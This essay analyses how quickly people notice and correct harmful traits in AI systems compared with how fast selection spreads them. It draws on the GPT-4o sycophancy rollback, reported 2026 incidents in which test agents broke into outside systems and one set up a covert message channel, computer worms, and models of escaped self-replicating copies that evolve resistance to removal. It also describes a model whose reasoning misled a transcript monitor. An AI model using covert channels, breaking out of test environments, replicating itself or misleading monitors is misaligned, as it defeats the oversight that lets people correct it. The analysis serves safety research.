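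People also had more influence on Moltbook than its rules implied. *When Agents Talk* calls the agents' behaviour "delegated agency" because they were carrying out instructions people had written. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites one press report that called the site "peak AI theater" and another that blamed human trolls for posts about an AI takeover. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security company's report calling Moltbook a network "any human can control". Some instructions that seemed to spread from agent to agent may therefore have spread because people posted or installed them.

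Researchers could settle this with records of which agents installed each skill file, where each agent found it, whether a person approved it, and what changed before the agent passed it on. They could then compare files that started out equally common and estimate s from how their shares changed. They could also tell whether a file spread only when owners approved it, which would be customers choosing as in any software market, or whether agents installed and reposted it by themselves, which would be closer to an ecosystem.

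A prompt can, in principle, spread without a developer's permission. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a text spread by itself between applications built on language models. On a network like Moltbook, agents would probably reword such a text as they passed it on. The rewording would create variation, but it could also remove whatever had made the text spread.

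## Timing human correction

If a harmful instruction began to spread between agents on a network like Moltbook, people would have to find out about it, decide to stop it, do something that worked and then deal with every copy. The correction time for any harmful trait divides into the same four stages:

- Noticing: somebody who could start a correction learns about the trait and understands that it is a problem.
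- Deciding: a person or organisation with the power to remove the trait chooses to do so.
- Acting: people prepare a remedy and start to apply it, for example by changing a system prompt, restoring an older model or releasing a patch (a small repair to a program).
- Reaching every copy: the remedy takes effect on all the systems that have the trait.

The stages often overlap, since a quick partial remedy may come before a complete one. Timing them separately is still useful, because speeding up a stage that takes an hour makes little difference if another takes three months.

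### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering version of GPT-4o is a good example of fast correction, because OpenAI controlled every copy and later published the dates.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, staff tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. In the April update, they wanted to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model flatter users. Only checks on the finished model could catch such a combined effect.

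| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought its behaviour slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects like suicide | No specific test for flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

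The testers who felt uneasy about the model came closest to catching the problem, but nobody explicitly identified flattery as the fault, and some of the staff who tried the model were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions, and it released the model.

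The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. A model that has learned to get approval will tend to score well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea, including delusional and destructive ones, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. OpenAI monitored feedback and usage data over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it expected to reduce much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.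 The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. According to The Decoder (2025), free users had the older model back by Tuesday 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day.

It therefore took about three days to notice the problem, hours to decide and take the first action, and about another day after the rollback began to reach every copy.

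OpenAI's control of the copies only partly explains this speed. The flattery appeared in ordinary conversations on a service with hundreds of millions of users, so complaints arrived almost at once. OpenAI could also return to the previous version without new training, though users lost whatever else the update had improved. Deciding can take much longer when some users want to keep what the company wants to remove. For example, OpenAI took 190 days to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good.

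The rollback returned flattery to its earlier level but did not eliminate it. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested still leaned towards the user's view. People complained about a sudden increase, and a trait that stays at a familiar level may never prompt a correction.

OpenAI changed its release process as well as the model. It said it would treat faults such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also started adding tests for sycophancy, planned early trials for volunteers before some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Most of these changes are meant to catch problems before release, while no customer has a copy that needs correcting. The rule on blocking releases may matter more, because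 in April some testers had already noticed something and the company overruled them.

Anthropic did catch a fault before release in February 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, still in training, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff noticed, went back to a version saved three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training from there. The fault had been present for at most three days of training, and customers never used a version that had it.

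### Behaviour that no customer sees

When a model misbehaves in a company's own tests, no customers are there to complain. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each case the company took weeks or months to find out.

OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another through an unauthorised channel on 12 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting breakdown in early July did not know about the channel or understand its significance. Their staff repaired the affected system, incidentally deleting the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new channel, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. A security alert led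 OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, and it connected the activity to the break-in a day later.

Somebody at OpenAI had therefore seen the problem about seven weeks before the company understood it. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale with GPT-4o, when testers felt uneasy and researchers knew about sycophancy, but nobody connected the two. A company has fully noticed a problem only when the information reaches someone who understands it and can stop the behaviour. A company that measures its delay from the first warning to the first response may miss most of it, especially if that response fixes the wrong thing.

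Anthropic's delays were longer. It started reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar criticised the roughly three months that the April incident had gone undetected.

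After the letter, Anthropic disclosed an even longer delay. Its July review had covered 141,006 test runs, using an AI agent to search the transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did). The search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across this group in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identifies the model as an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The finished Opus 4.6 went on sale in February, and three newer flagships followed before staff found the incident.

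Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but it is weaker evidence about harmful behaviour that leaves no such signs, because the first scan would have discarded those transcripts.

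People acted quickly once they knew what had happened. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, and contacted its testing partner and the affected organisations four days later. But the April incident had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days, counting from the last day of the month. With a delay that long, cutting a rollback from a day to an hour would shorten the total time by about 1%.

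These delays probably understate the problem, because we can calculate a delay only for an incident that somebody has found. Anthropic's longest delay would have been about three months based on its first search, but its second look raised that to about seven months.

### Questions from the European Union

Public authorities usually start later than the company and take longer to decide. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The companies had already disclosed the incidents, so the Commission did not have to discover them.

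On 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU had started asking questions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. By then, more than four months had passed since both disclosures, and each company had released two new flagship models.

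Some of the delay is due to an unsettled legal question. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers such cases. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Better monitoring of the models would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what the law covers.

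It would be unfair to judge the Commission by the five days OpenAI took to deal with GPT-4o. The companies had already stopped the tests, so the EU had nothing in progress to halt. This is also among the first uses of the Commission's new powers, and companies accused of breaking a law should have time to answer. An investigation that takes a year could still make developers more careful, since fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, but a process that needs two months to send its first questions can't stop something that is still spreading.

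### Slammer and Conficker

OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their own tests, and the EU at least knew which companies to ask. Computer worms are harder to correct. They copy themselves from one computer to another over a network, so the copies sit on machines owned by thousands or millions of different people.

The Slammer worm began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It reached at least 75,000 machines, and its traffic contributed to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), an earlier account by the same researchers, puts the worm's initial doubling time at 8.5 seconds.

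The Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds, so one copy could become 1,000 in about 85 seconds. To stop it at 1,000 machines, defenders would have had to notice it, agree on a remedy and apply it across the internet within that time. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes and would have needed about six hours to reach 1,000 copies. An AI replicator that doubled every 2.4 hours would need a day.

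Within an hour, many network operators were already blocking Slammer's traffic. Blocking was unusually easy because the traffic was simple to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. It reduced congestion but did not limit the number of infected machines, because the worm had by then infected almost every vulnerable one.

Slammer was also easy to notice because it flooded the networks it used. Moore and colleagues point out that if it had stopped after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

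A patch for the flaw had existed for about six months when the worm appeared, but the machines that needed it did not have it. For anything that spreads this fast, correction has to be in place before the spread begins.

Conficker spread more slowly, and defenders had time to organise. Researchers first detected it in November 2008. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, and in January 2009 about a third of machines still lacked the patch. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) covers what happened next, using almost six years of data.

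Infected machines looked for new instructions each day at 250 web addresses, which the worm generated by a formula. Its makers had to register only one of these to take control, while the defenders had to block them all. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a working group to block the addresses. They largely succeeded, but in March small errors twice let the makers update some machines. The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day. In April, some infected machines started selling their owners fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought.

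The worm's makers eventually lost control of the infected machines and abandoned them. Yet nearly a million were still infected six years after the outbreak. In the median country, the number of infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, removing half of them takes about 18 months and removing 99% takes about ten years.

Several governments and industry groups had set up centres to help owners clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues compared countries with and without such centres and found no visible effect on the speed of cleaning. The worm made removal harder by switching off Windows updates and antivirus programs. Cleaning even seemed slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP, an old version of Windows. Many infections may therefore have ended only when the owner bought a new computer.

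Conficker is a slightly pessimistic guide to how well people could clean up a dangerous AI replicator. Some internet providers may have made little effort because the worm was no longer doing much harm, and they might work harder against an active threat. A large model also uses far more of a machine's computing power than the worm did, so the machine's owner is more likely to notice it. But the worm's makers had given up by then, and a population of copies that people kept improving, or that changed by itself, would probably be harder to clean up.

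Stopping harm is also different from removing copies. The working group stopped most of the harm within months, but some copies remained after six years. The machines still infected were a risk, because some also had GameoverZeus, a separate malicious program.

### Correction times and AI monitoring

Who controls the copies explains much of the difference between these cases, but a developer that controls every copy can still be slow to act if it doesn't know there is a problem.

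| Who controls the copies | Case | Slowest stage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, before release | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Not published | At most three days of training to notice |
| One developer, with a flaw users can see | GPT-4o, 2025 | Noticing | About five days in all |
| One developer, with behaviour seen only in tests | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Noticing | Ten weeks to about seven months to notice |
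| Businesses that built an open-weight model into their products | DoorDash's estimate, 2026 | Reaching every copy | Up to six months to replace an embedded model |
| Owners of at least 75,000 machines | Slammer, 2003 | Reaching every copy | Blocking within an hour, after the worm had finished spreading |
| Owners of millions of machines | Conficker, from 2008 | Reaching every copy | Unfinished after six years |

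AI monitoring helps most with noticing problems. Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents within days, several days before OpenAI's own alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI with much of the detection and analysis. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, which would have taken one person about 77 working years at a minute per transcript.

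A monitor that acts while the model is working can shorten the next two stages as well. Anthropic now uses one that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Its builders made that decision in advance, so nobody has to meet before it acts. This works best when the harmful behaviour is easy to define and blocking harmless behaviour by mistake does little harm. Moore and colleagues make a similar point about the Slammer worm. If it had used a common channel such as ordinary web traffic, blocking that channel could have done more damage than the worm.

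Monitors can also be wrong. Anthropic tested several on its first three incidents. Its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, although it had built them with these incidents in mind. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation in which nobody was being harmed. If people remove only the variants that such a monitor flags, the variants best at misleading it will remain.

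A monitor's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. The four incidents involved seven runs in all. A company that reviewed a random 5% of its transcripts with a perfect monitor would have a 70% chance of missing all seven.

More warnings do not necessarily speed up decisions. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one its monitors flagged. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. In April the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. The review burden grows with the number of transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce about 48,000 false alarms in 481 million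 transcripts. At five minutes each, reading them would take one person two years of full-time work.

Monitoring does little to speed up the removal of copies on other people's machines. The Conficker researchers had daily records of most of the world's infected machines for more than five years. They could see which networks the machines were on, but the owners still had to clean them.

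## Comparing the speed of selection with the speed of correction

Whether correction is fast enough depends on how quickly the problem spreads. Removing half of Conficker's infections took about 18 months, which is far too slow for something that doubles every few days but would be fast enough for a trait that takes ten years to become common.

An AI population can get worse in two ways, which need separate calculations. A harmful trait can spread to a larger share of the population, or the number of copies can grow, even if they are all identical.

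### When a trait spreads through a population

Suppose a harmful trait starts at a 1% share and people remove it after a correction time T. The formula for time to a majority, solved for the selection advantage, gives the advantage the trait needs to become the majority first:

s = 99^(g/T) − 1

where g is the generation time. If a firm replaces its agents every week and takes ten weeks to correct a bad trait, s must be 0.58, so the firm would have to copy agents with the trait 58% more than the others. If correction takes 50 weeks, an advantage of about 10% is enough.

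A majority is an arbitrary threshold, since an agent that deletes customers' files does serious harm even at a share of 1%. For a trait that becomes intolerable at 10%, the 99 in the formula becomes 11, and the firm with the ten-week delay would correct it too late at s = 0.27.

### When copies multiply

In an illustrative example, one copy escapes, the population doubles every three days, and nobody removes any copies for 30 days. Nobody has measured these figures for a real escape, but Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time "of days" for small models on cheap devices, so three days is a reasonable guess. The population doubles ten times in 30 days, reaching 1,024 copies. If removal had started on day 15, there would have been 32 copies to remove.

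The population grows by 26% a day, so people must remove about a fifth of it each day to stop the growth. If they remove 10% a day, it still doubles every five and a half days. If they remove 30% a day, it shrinks, but it takes about 55 days to fall from 1,024 copies to one, which is longer than the original delay.

Conficker infections fell by about 0.13% a day, roughly 160 times slower than the 20% a day needed here. This comparison somewhat understates how fast people can clean up infections, because the 0.13% is net of any new infections and many of the people responsible for cleanup had little reason to hurry.

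A developer who had shown that no trait was spreading could still have 1,024 copies to find, because identical copies would give the same result.

### Why steady leakage matters

Escaped copies can persist as a group even when every lineage among them is dying out. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) describes a coding agent that is allowed to copy itself to work on large tasks in parallel. A small fraction of the copies start making more copies outside the permitted environment. Monitoring removes the escaped copies quickly enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average. Every escaped lineage therefore disappears eventually, but the permitted agents keep starting new ones.

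Let a be the number of new escapes per generation and m the average number of successors per escaped copy, where a copy that survives counts as its own successor. Once the escaped population N has settled, the successors and the new arrivals together must equal N, so N = mN + a. Therefore

N = a / (1 − m)

With a = 10 and m = 0.8, the population settles at 50, of which 40 are successors and 10 are new arrivals. An inspector who followed one lineage at a time would see each one die out and might conclude that containment was working.

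Either halving the number of escapes or cutting m from 0.8 to 0.6 would reduce the population to 25. If m rose to 0.95, the population would settle at 200, although every lineage would still be shrinking.

The escaped population never levels off if the permitted population keeps growing. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 permitted copies, whose number grows by 10% each generation, with one escape per 100 copies each generation. With m still at 0.8, there would be about 330 escaped copies after 24 generations, and the number would be rising by 10% a generation. Cadotte concludes that a safety case has to limit new escapes as well as the lifetime of old ones.

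Leaks can occur without any harmful trait. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The prompt said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected. Anthropic's first review found one incident per 47,000 test runs. These incidents were break-ins, not escaped copies. If copies escaped at the same rate, it would take 470,000 runs per generation to produce ten escapes.

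A steady supply of short-lived escapes also gives evolution more chances to produce a copy that can spread. Cadotte compares this to a virus that spreads poorly in people but keeps crossing over from animals. Suppose one escaped copy in 10,000 changes in a way that lets it leave more than one successor. A standing population of 50 would produce such a copy about once every 200 generations, or 20 months at three days per generation. A population of five would take over 16 years. Many of these variants would die out by chance while still rare, so the wait for one that becomes established would be longer.

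Selection can raise the leakage rate even if every agent behaves exactly as it did in testing. Suppose 99% of a company's permitted agents have a 0.1% chance of making an unauthorised copy, and the other 1% have a 2% chance but also work faster, so the company copies them more. The average chance starts at 0.12%. By the time the faster agents are half the population, it is 1.05%, almost nine times as high. If the company had set a limit of 0.5% for the average, it would have exceeded it.

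### Four kinds of selection compared

The table applies the formula for how traits spread to the places where selection can act. The generation and correction times come from the cases described earlier, except for the week between customers' decisions, which is an assumption. The fifth column gives the advantage a trait would need to go from 1% to a majority within the longest correction time listed.

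| Where selection acts | Generation time | Plausible advantage (s) | Correction time | Advantage needed | Who can correct | Which is faster, and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' releases | 10 weeks | 0.2 to 0.27 | 5 days to 7 months | 3.5 | The developer | Correction. High for visible traits, moderate for hidden ones |
| Customers' choices | 1 week | 0.05 to 0.3 | Days to 6 months | 0.19 | The host, or each business that built the model in | Correction for hosted models (moderate); too close to call for embedded ones |
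| Self-rewriting agents | 8.4 hours to 3 days | 0.1 to 1 | 1 week, with weekly reviews | 0.26 to 6 | The team that runs the program | Selection, if generations are short. Moderate |
| Replicators | 2.4 hours to 3 days | 0.14, if copies differ | 18 months to remove half | Under 0.03 | Thousands of owners and network operators | Selection. Moderate, and only if copies inherit differences |

The advantages are the least well-supported figures in the table. The figure for releases is Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in revenue growth, which is probably larger than the advantage any single trait could give. For customers, the low figure comes from the copying rule used by Willis and colleagues, and the high one from the sales pitches that people preferred 56.2% of the time. An agent that raised its score on the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests from 50% to 90% by cheating would have s = 1. The 0.14 for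 replicators is hypothetical and based on how much inherited notes helped agents in a laboratory.

Even so, the conclusion about releases would hold even with a large error. For a hidden trait that went unnoticed for seven months to change that conclusion, customers and developers would have to favour it four and a half times as much as its rivals in every release, and no trait in the evidence is favoured nearly that much.

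But the smooth curve behind that figure describes the whole market. Within one product, a developer can release a model with a new trait to every user at once, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o. In such cases, it makes more sense to compare the correction time with the time until the next release. OpenAI needed five days to correct the model and had about ten weeks before the next release, so it could undo the change before building on it. Anthropic released three newer flagship models before it found the earliest break-in by one of its models, and a fault in that model's training could have passed to all three.

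Whether customers can replace a model before a trait spreads depends on how deeply they have built the model into their products. At s = 0.3 and one decision a week, a trait needs about four months to reach a majority, so a replacement that takes six months would come too late. At s = 0.05, the trait needs almost two years.

The range for self-rewriting agents is wide because nobody has measured their generation time directly. Between weekly reviews, 20 generations pass if each takes 8.4 hours, but only two or three if each takes three days. Selection outpacing correction is also less serious here than in the other cases, because the team can stop the program and customers may never have used the agents.

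### When those in charge want the trait

Every correction time in the table applies only if somebody who can remove the trait wants to. If those people profit from the trait, they may never act, and then even a trait that takes ten years to spread will do so before anyone removes it. For this reason, platforms could keep the companion chatbot for lonely people running indefinitely.

Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that selecting AIs for engagement can do harm, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. But he objects to calling such AIs selfish. Müller and colleagues had asked who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry thinks calling the AIs selfish is like accusing a poodle's genes of manipulating people who like fluffy dogs.

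That dispute affects the remedy but not how long the trait lasts. Boudry's description is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a government can fine or sue a company that chooses a harmful trait.

Fines have to be large enough, though, and a slow case weakens them because the company keeps profiting while it runs. Suppose a trait brings a large company extra profit worth 2% of its yearly turnover. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would cancel 18 months of that profit. If the case took two years, the company would still gain overall after paying the fine, unless it also had to remove the trait or compensate the people it had harmed.

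### Whether imperfect control breeds resistance

Müller and colleagues argue that trying to control an evolving AI will make it harder to control, because any measure that is not completely effective leaves survivors, and these will tend to be the copies best able to get around it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the precedents of bacteria that became resistant to antibiotics and pests that became resistant to pesticides. Even doses too low to stop bacteria growing can select for resistant variants, according to *Recognition–decision–execution*, a paper on antimicrobial design.

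To see when this would defeat the people in control, suppose 10,000 copies are at large and 100 of them have an inherited way of avoiding removal. Each round, the population doubles and then defenders remove some of the copies.

| Ordinary copies removed per round | Resistant copies removed per round | Ordinary copies after five rounds | Resistant copies after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 24,600 | 538 |
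| 90% | 80% | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | 40% | 3 | 249 |

Selection favours resistance in every row. Selection is weak in the first row (s = 0.17) because defenders remove few copies of either kind. In the second row s is 1, so resistance spreads much faster, but the population is dying out, and the defenders win even though their measure is imperfect.

The third row is the case that worries Müller and colleagues. The total falls from 10,000 to 223 in four rounds, which would look like success, and then starts to rise. Almost all the remaining copies are resistant, and their number grows by 20% a round. The total passes 10,000 again in the 26th round, about 11 weeks from the start if a round takes three days.

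So control can work without being perfect. In a population that doubles each round, it has to remove more than half of the most resistant copies each round to reduce their number. Müller and colleagues are right that selection will keep favoring copies that are harder to remove, and every surviving copy is another chance for a more resistant variant to appear.

The comparison with bacteria also requires inherited differences, which exact copies of a file lack. If a replicator's descendants all had the same weights and notes, they could not become resistant, however long people took to remove them.

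### What malware suggests

Boudry accepts that AIs reproducing in the wild would probably be very hard to stamp out, but expects an arms race that neither side wins for good. His main precedent is malware. A new virus may have an early advantage, and some viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up before every computer was infected, and after decades there has been no real catastrophe. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) also thinks the threat is less novel than it seems.

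The history of computer worms supports both Boudry's claim that failing to eradicate something need not lead to catastrophe and Müller and colleagues' claim that eradication usually fails. Defenders were too slow to contain Slammer, but it infected only a small part of the internet, and the damage was temporary. They prevented most of the harm from Conficker but still had not eradicated it six years later.

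An AI replicator that doubled every three days would spread far more slowly than Slammer, so defenders would have time to meet, write a patch and test it.

Getting owners to install the patch is harder. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of real-world cybersecurity harm to publicly known flaws that have been patched on only some devices. Boudry expects well-behaved AIs to hunt down the feral ones. The well-behaved AIs might find unpatched devices quickly, but they would still need access and legal authority to repair a stranger's television box.

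Malware may also be too comforting a precedent. A worm like Slammer stops growing when it runs out of machines with the one flaw it can use, even if nobody removes a single copy. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator could work out how to use unfamiliar devices by itself, so it might keep finding new machines. This would matter more than a slightly faster doubling time, because it would remove the limit that stopped Slammer.

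Boudry gives two further precedents from biology, that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less deadly over time. These are weaker because they rest on a parasite's need to keep its host alive long enough to spread, and the hosts of an AI replicator would be devices, not people. Selection might favour copies that left a device working well enough for its owner not to notice, but it would not penalise copies for harming people elsewhere, for example by stealing money to rent more computers.

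### Permission for each copy

If selection is too fast, people can try to change the quantities in these calculations. The most direct way is to require a person's permission for every copy, and Müller and colleagues want such control to be central and complete. This would turn an ecosystem into a breeder scenario and limit population growth as well as selection. Rana and Singh propose a narrower version that would bar high-impact agents from buying cloud computing themselves or deploying themselves without supervision.

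One difficulty is that an agent can leave descendants in several ways. Cadotte lists copying, branching off a new version, starting another instance, moving to another host, building a successor, and passing on working notes. A rule that covered only copying weights would miss most of them.

People also can't carefully consider each of 10,000 agents that start at once. A program could approve them, but then agents that passed its checks would multiply. Limiting the total number of copies may be more practical. If a project can create only 10,000 copies in total and one in 1,000 escapes, ten escape. At m = 0.8, they and their successors add up to 50, counting each copy once for every generation it lasts. Without a limit, ten escapes per generation would keep 50 copies at large for as long as the project ran.

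### A ban on releasing self-replicating agents

Both sides of the dispute support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Boudry supports it even though he generally distrusts precaution. He blames opposition to genetically modified Golden Rice for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth, and thinks the suspension of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine led to deaths. But a ban on release would sacrifice little, because companies could still run large numbers of agents on their own computers, and few useful jobs require software that spreads to other people's machines without permission.

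The main argument against a ban is that it would not work. Criminals already break the law by spreading malware, and Boudry himself thinks an accidental or deliberate release is bound to happen at some point. The effect of reducing releases depends on m, the average number of successors each escaped copy leaves. If m is 0.8, cutting releases from ten per generation to one reduces the standing population from 50 to five. If the population doubles every three days, starting with one founder instead of ten delays its growth by only ten days.

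Ten days might still be worth having, and a ban would also give authorities a reason to act before anyone had proved harm. The ban would need a careful definition, or it could cover an ordinary coding agent that starts helpers on its owner's servers.

Developers, however, have loosened their own rules on autonomous replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first listed it as a threshold for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

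### More frequent reviews

A team that cannot slow its agents down can review them more often. With generations of 8.4 hours, a trait needs s = 0.26 to spread to a majority of agents between weekly reviews. With daily reviews, it would need s = 4, meaning the program would have to copy it five times as much as its rivals.

This costs staff time, and even daily reviews can miss the rare failures that Müller and colleagues warn about.

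Reviews can also fail because of their timing. Cadotte proves that a population can grow when people alternate between two controls, even if either control would wipe it out when used continuously. Suppose a replicator runs on servers and home devices, and each copy puts two copies on the other kind of machine and then shuts down. Defenders clean servers one week and home devices the next. If the copies start on home devices in a week when defenders are cleaning servers, they move to servers just as the defenders switch to home devices. The population doubles every week, although cleaning either kind of machine for two weeks in a row would have eliminated it.

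### Limits on inheritance

Another option is to let agents multiply but restrict what they pass on. Similarly, most cells in an animal's body can divide, but only a separate line of reproductive cells contributes to offspring, so the offspring don't inherit changes in its skin cells. Cadotte suggests that designers separately check how many copies a lineage can make and which of its traits later copies can inherit.

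A company could make every new agent from one approved original and delete agents' notes at the end of each job, which would leave no lasting differences between agents for selection to act on. The company could also require a signature on each approved variant, as Rana and Singh propose, so that altered copies would not run on its systems.

The drawback is that agents stop learning from one another. Inherited notes helped the agents in Zhou and Freeman's experiment considerably, and a company would be reluctant to give up that gain. It could instead collect notes for a week and let a person choose which to add to the original. This would keep some of the benefit and make each generation a week long.

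Agents may also find other places to leave information. OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board, and deleting each agent's own notes would not have cleared it. Limiting inheritance also does not slow growth in the number of agents.

### Deployments that people can recall

Keeping models on a provider's servers, or giving each variant a licence the developer can revoke, shortens the last stage of correction. Recall helps even when nobody understands the fault, if there is an acceptable older version to go back to. It doesn't speed up noticing the fault, which was the slowest stage in most single-developer cases.

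Anyone who can recall a model can also do so for bad reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. A hospital abroad that had built its software on one of them would have had good reason to prefer an open-weight model. Recall is easiest to justify for agents that can copy or rewrite themselves, because the speed of correction matters most for them, and harder for a model that only answers questions.

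### Different rewards

The remaining option is to change which variants succeed. This can work without inspecting every copy, and it is the only one of these measures that deals directly with people who profit from a harmful trait. For example, a platform could rank chatbots by whether users are still glad of the conversation a month later, instead of by minutes spent chatting. A court could make companies pay for harm to people who were not their customers.

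When a correction works by making people copy a harmful trait less often, its speed depends on the speed of selection. If the trait has reached half the population and a new rule makes people copy it 10% less than its rivals, it takes 44 generations to fall to 1%. That is about 15 days for agents with generations of 8.4 hours, but more than eight years for flagship models. A developer who knows of a fault in a flagship model should therefore retrain it instead of waiting for the market to penalise it.

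A new reward can also have new flaws. Agents can game even the objective tests that Harris recommends, and Lo and Zhao showed that faster search makes a wrong target more dangerous. A company can reduce this risk by trying the new reward on part of its population and checking the results by another method before applying it to the rest.
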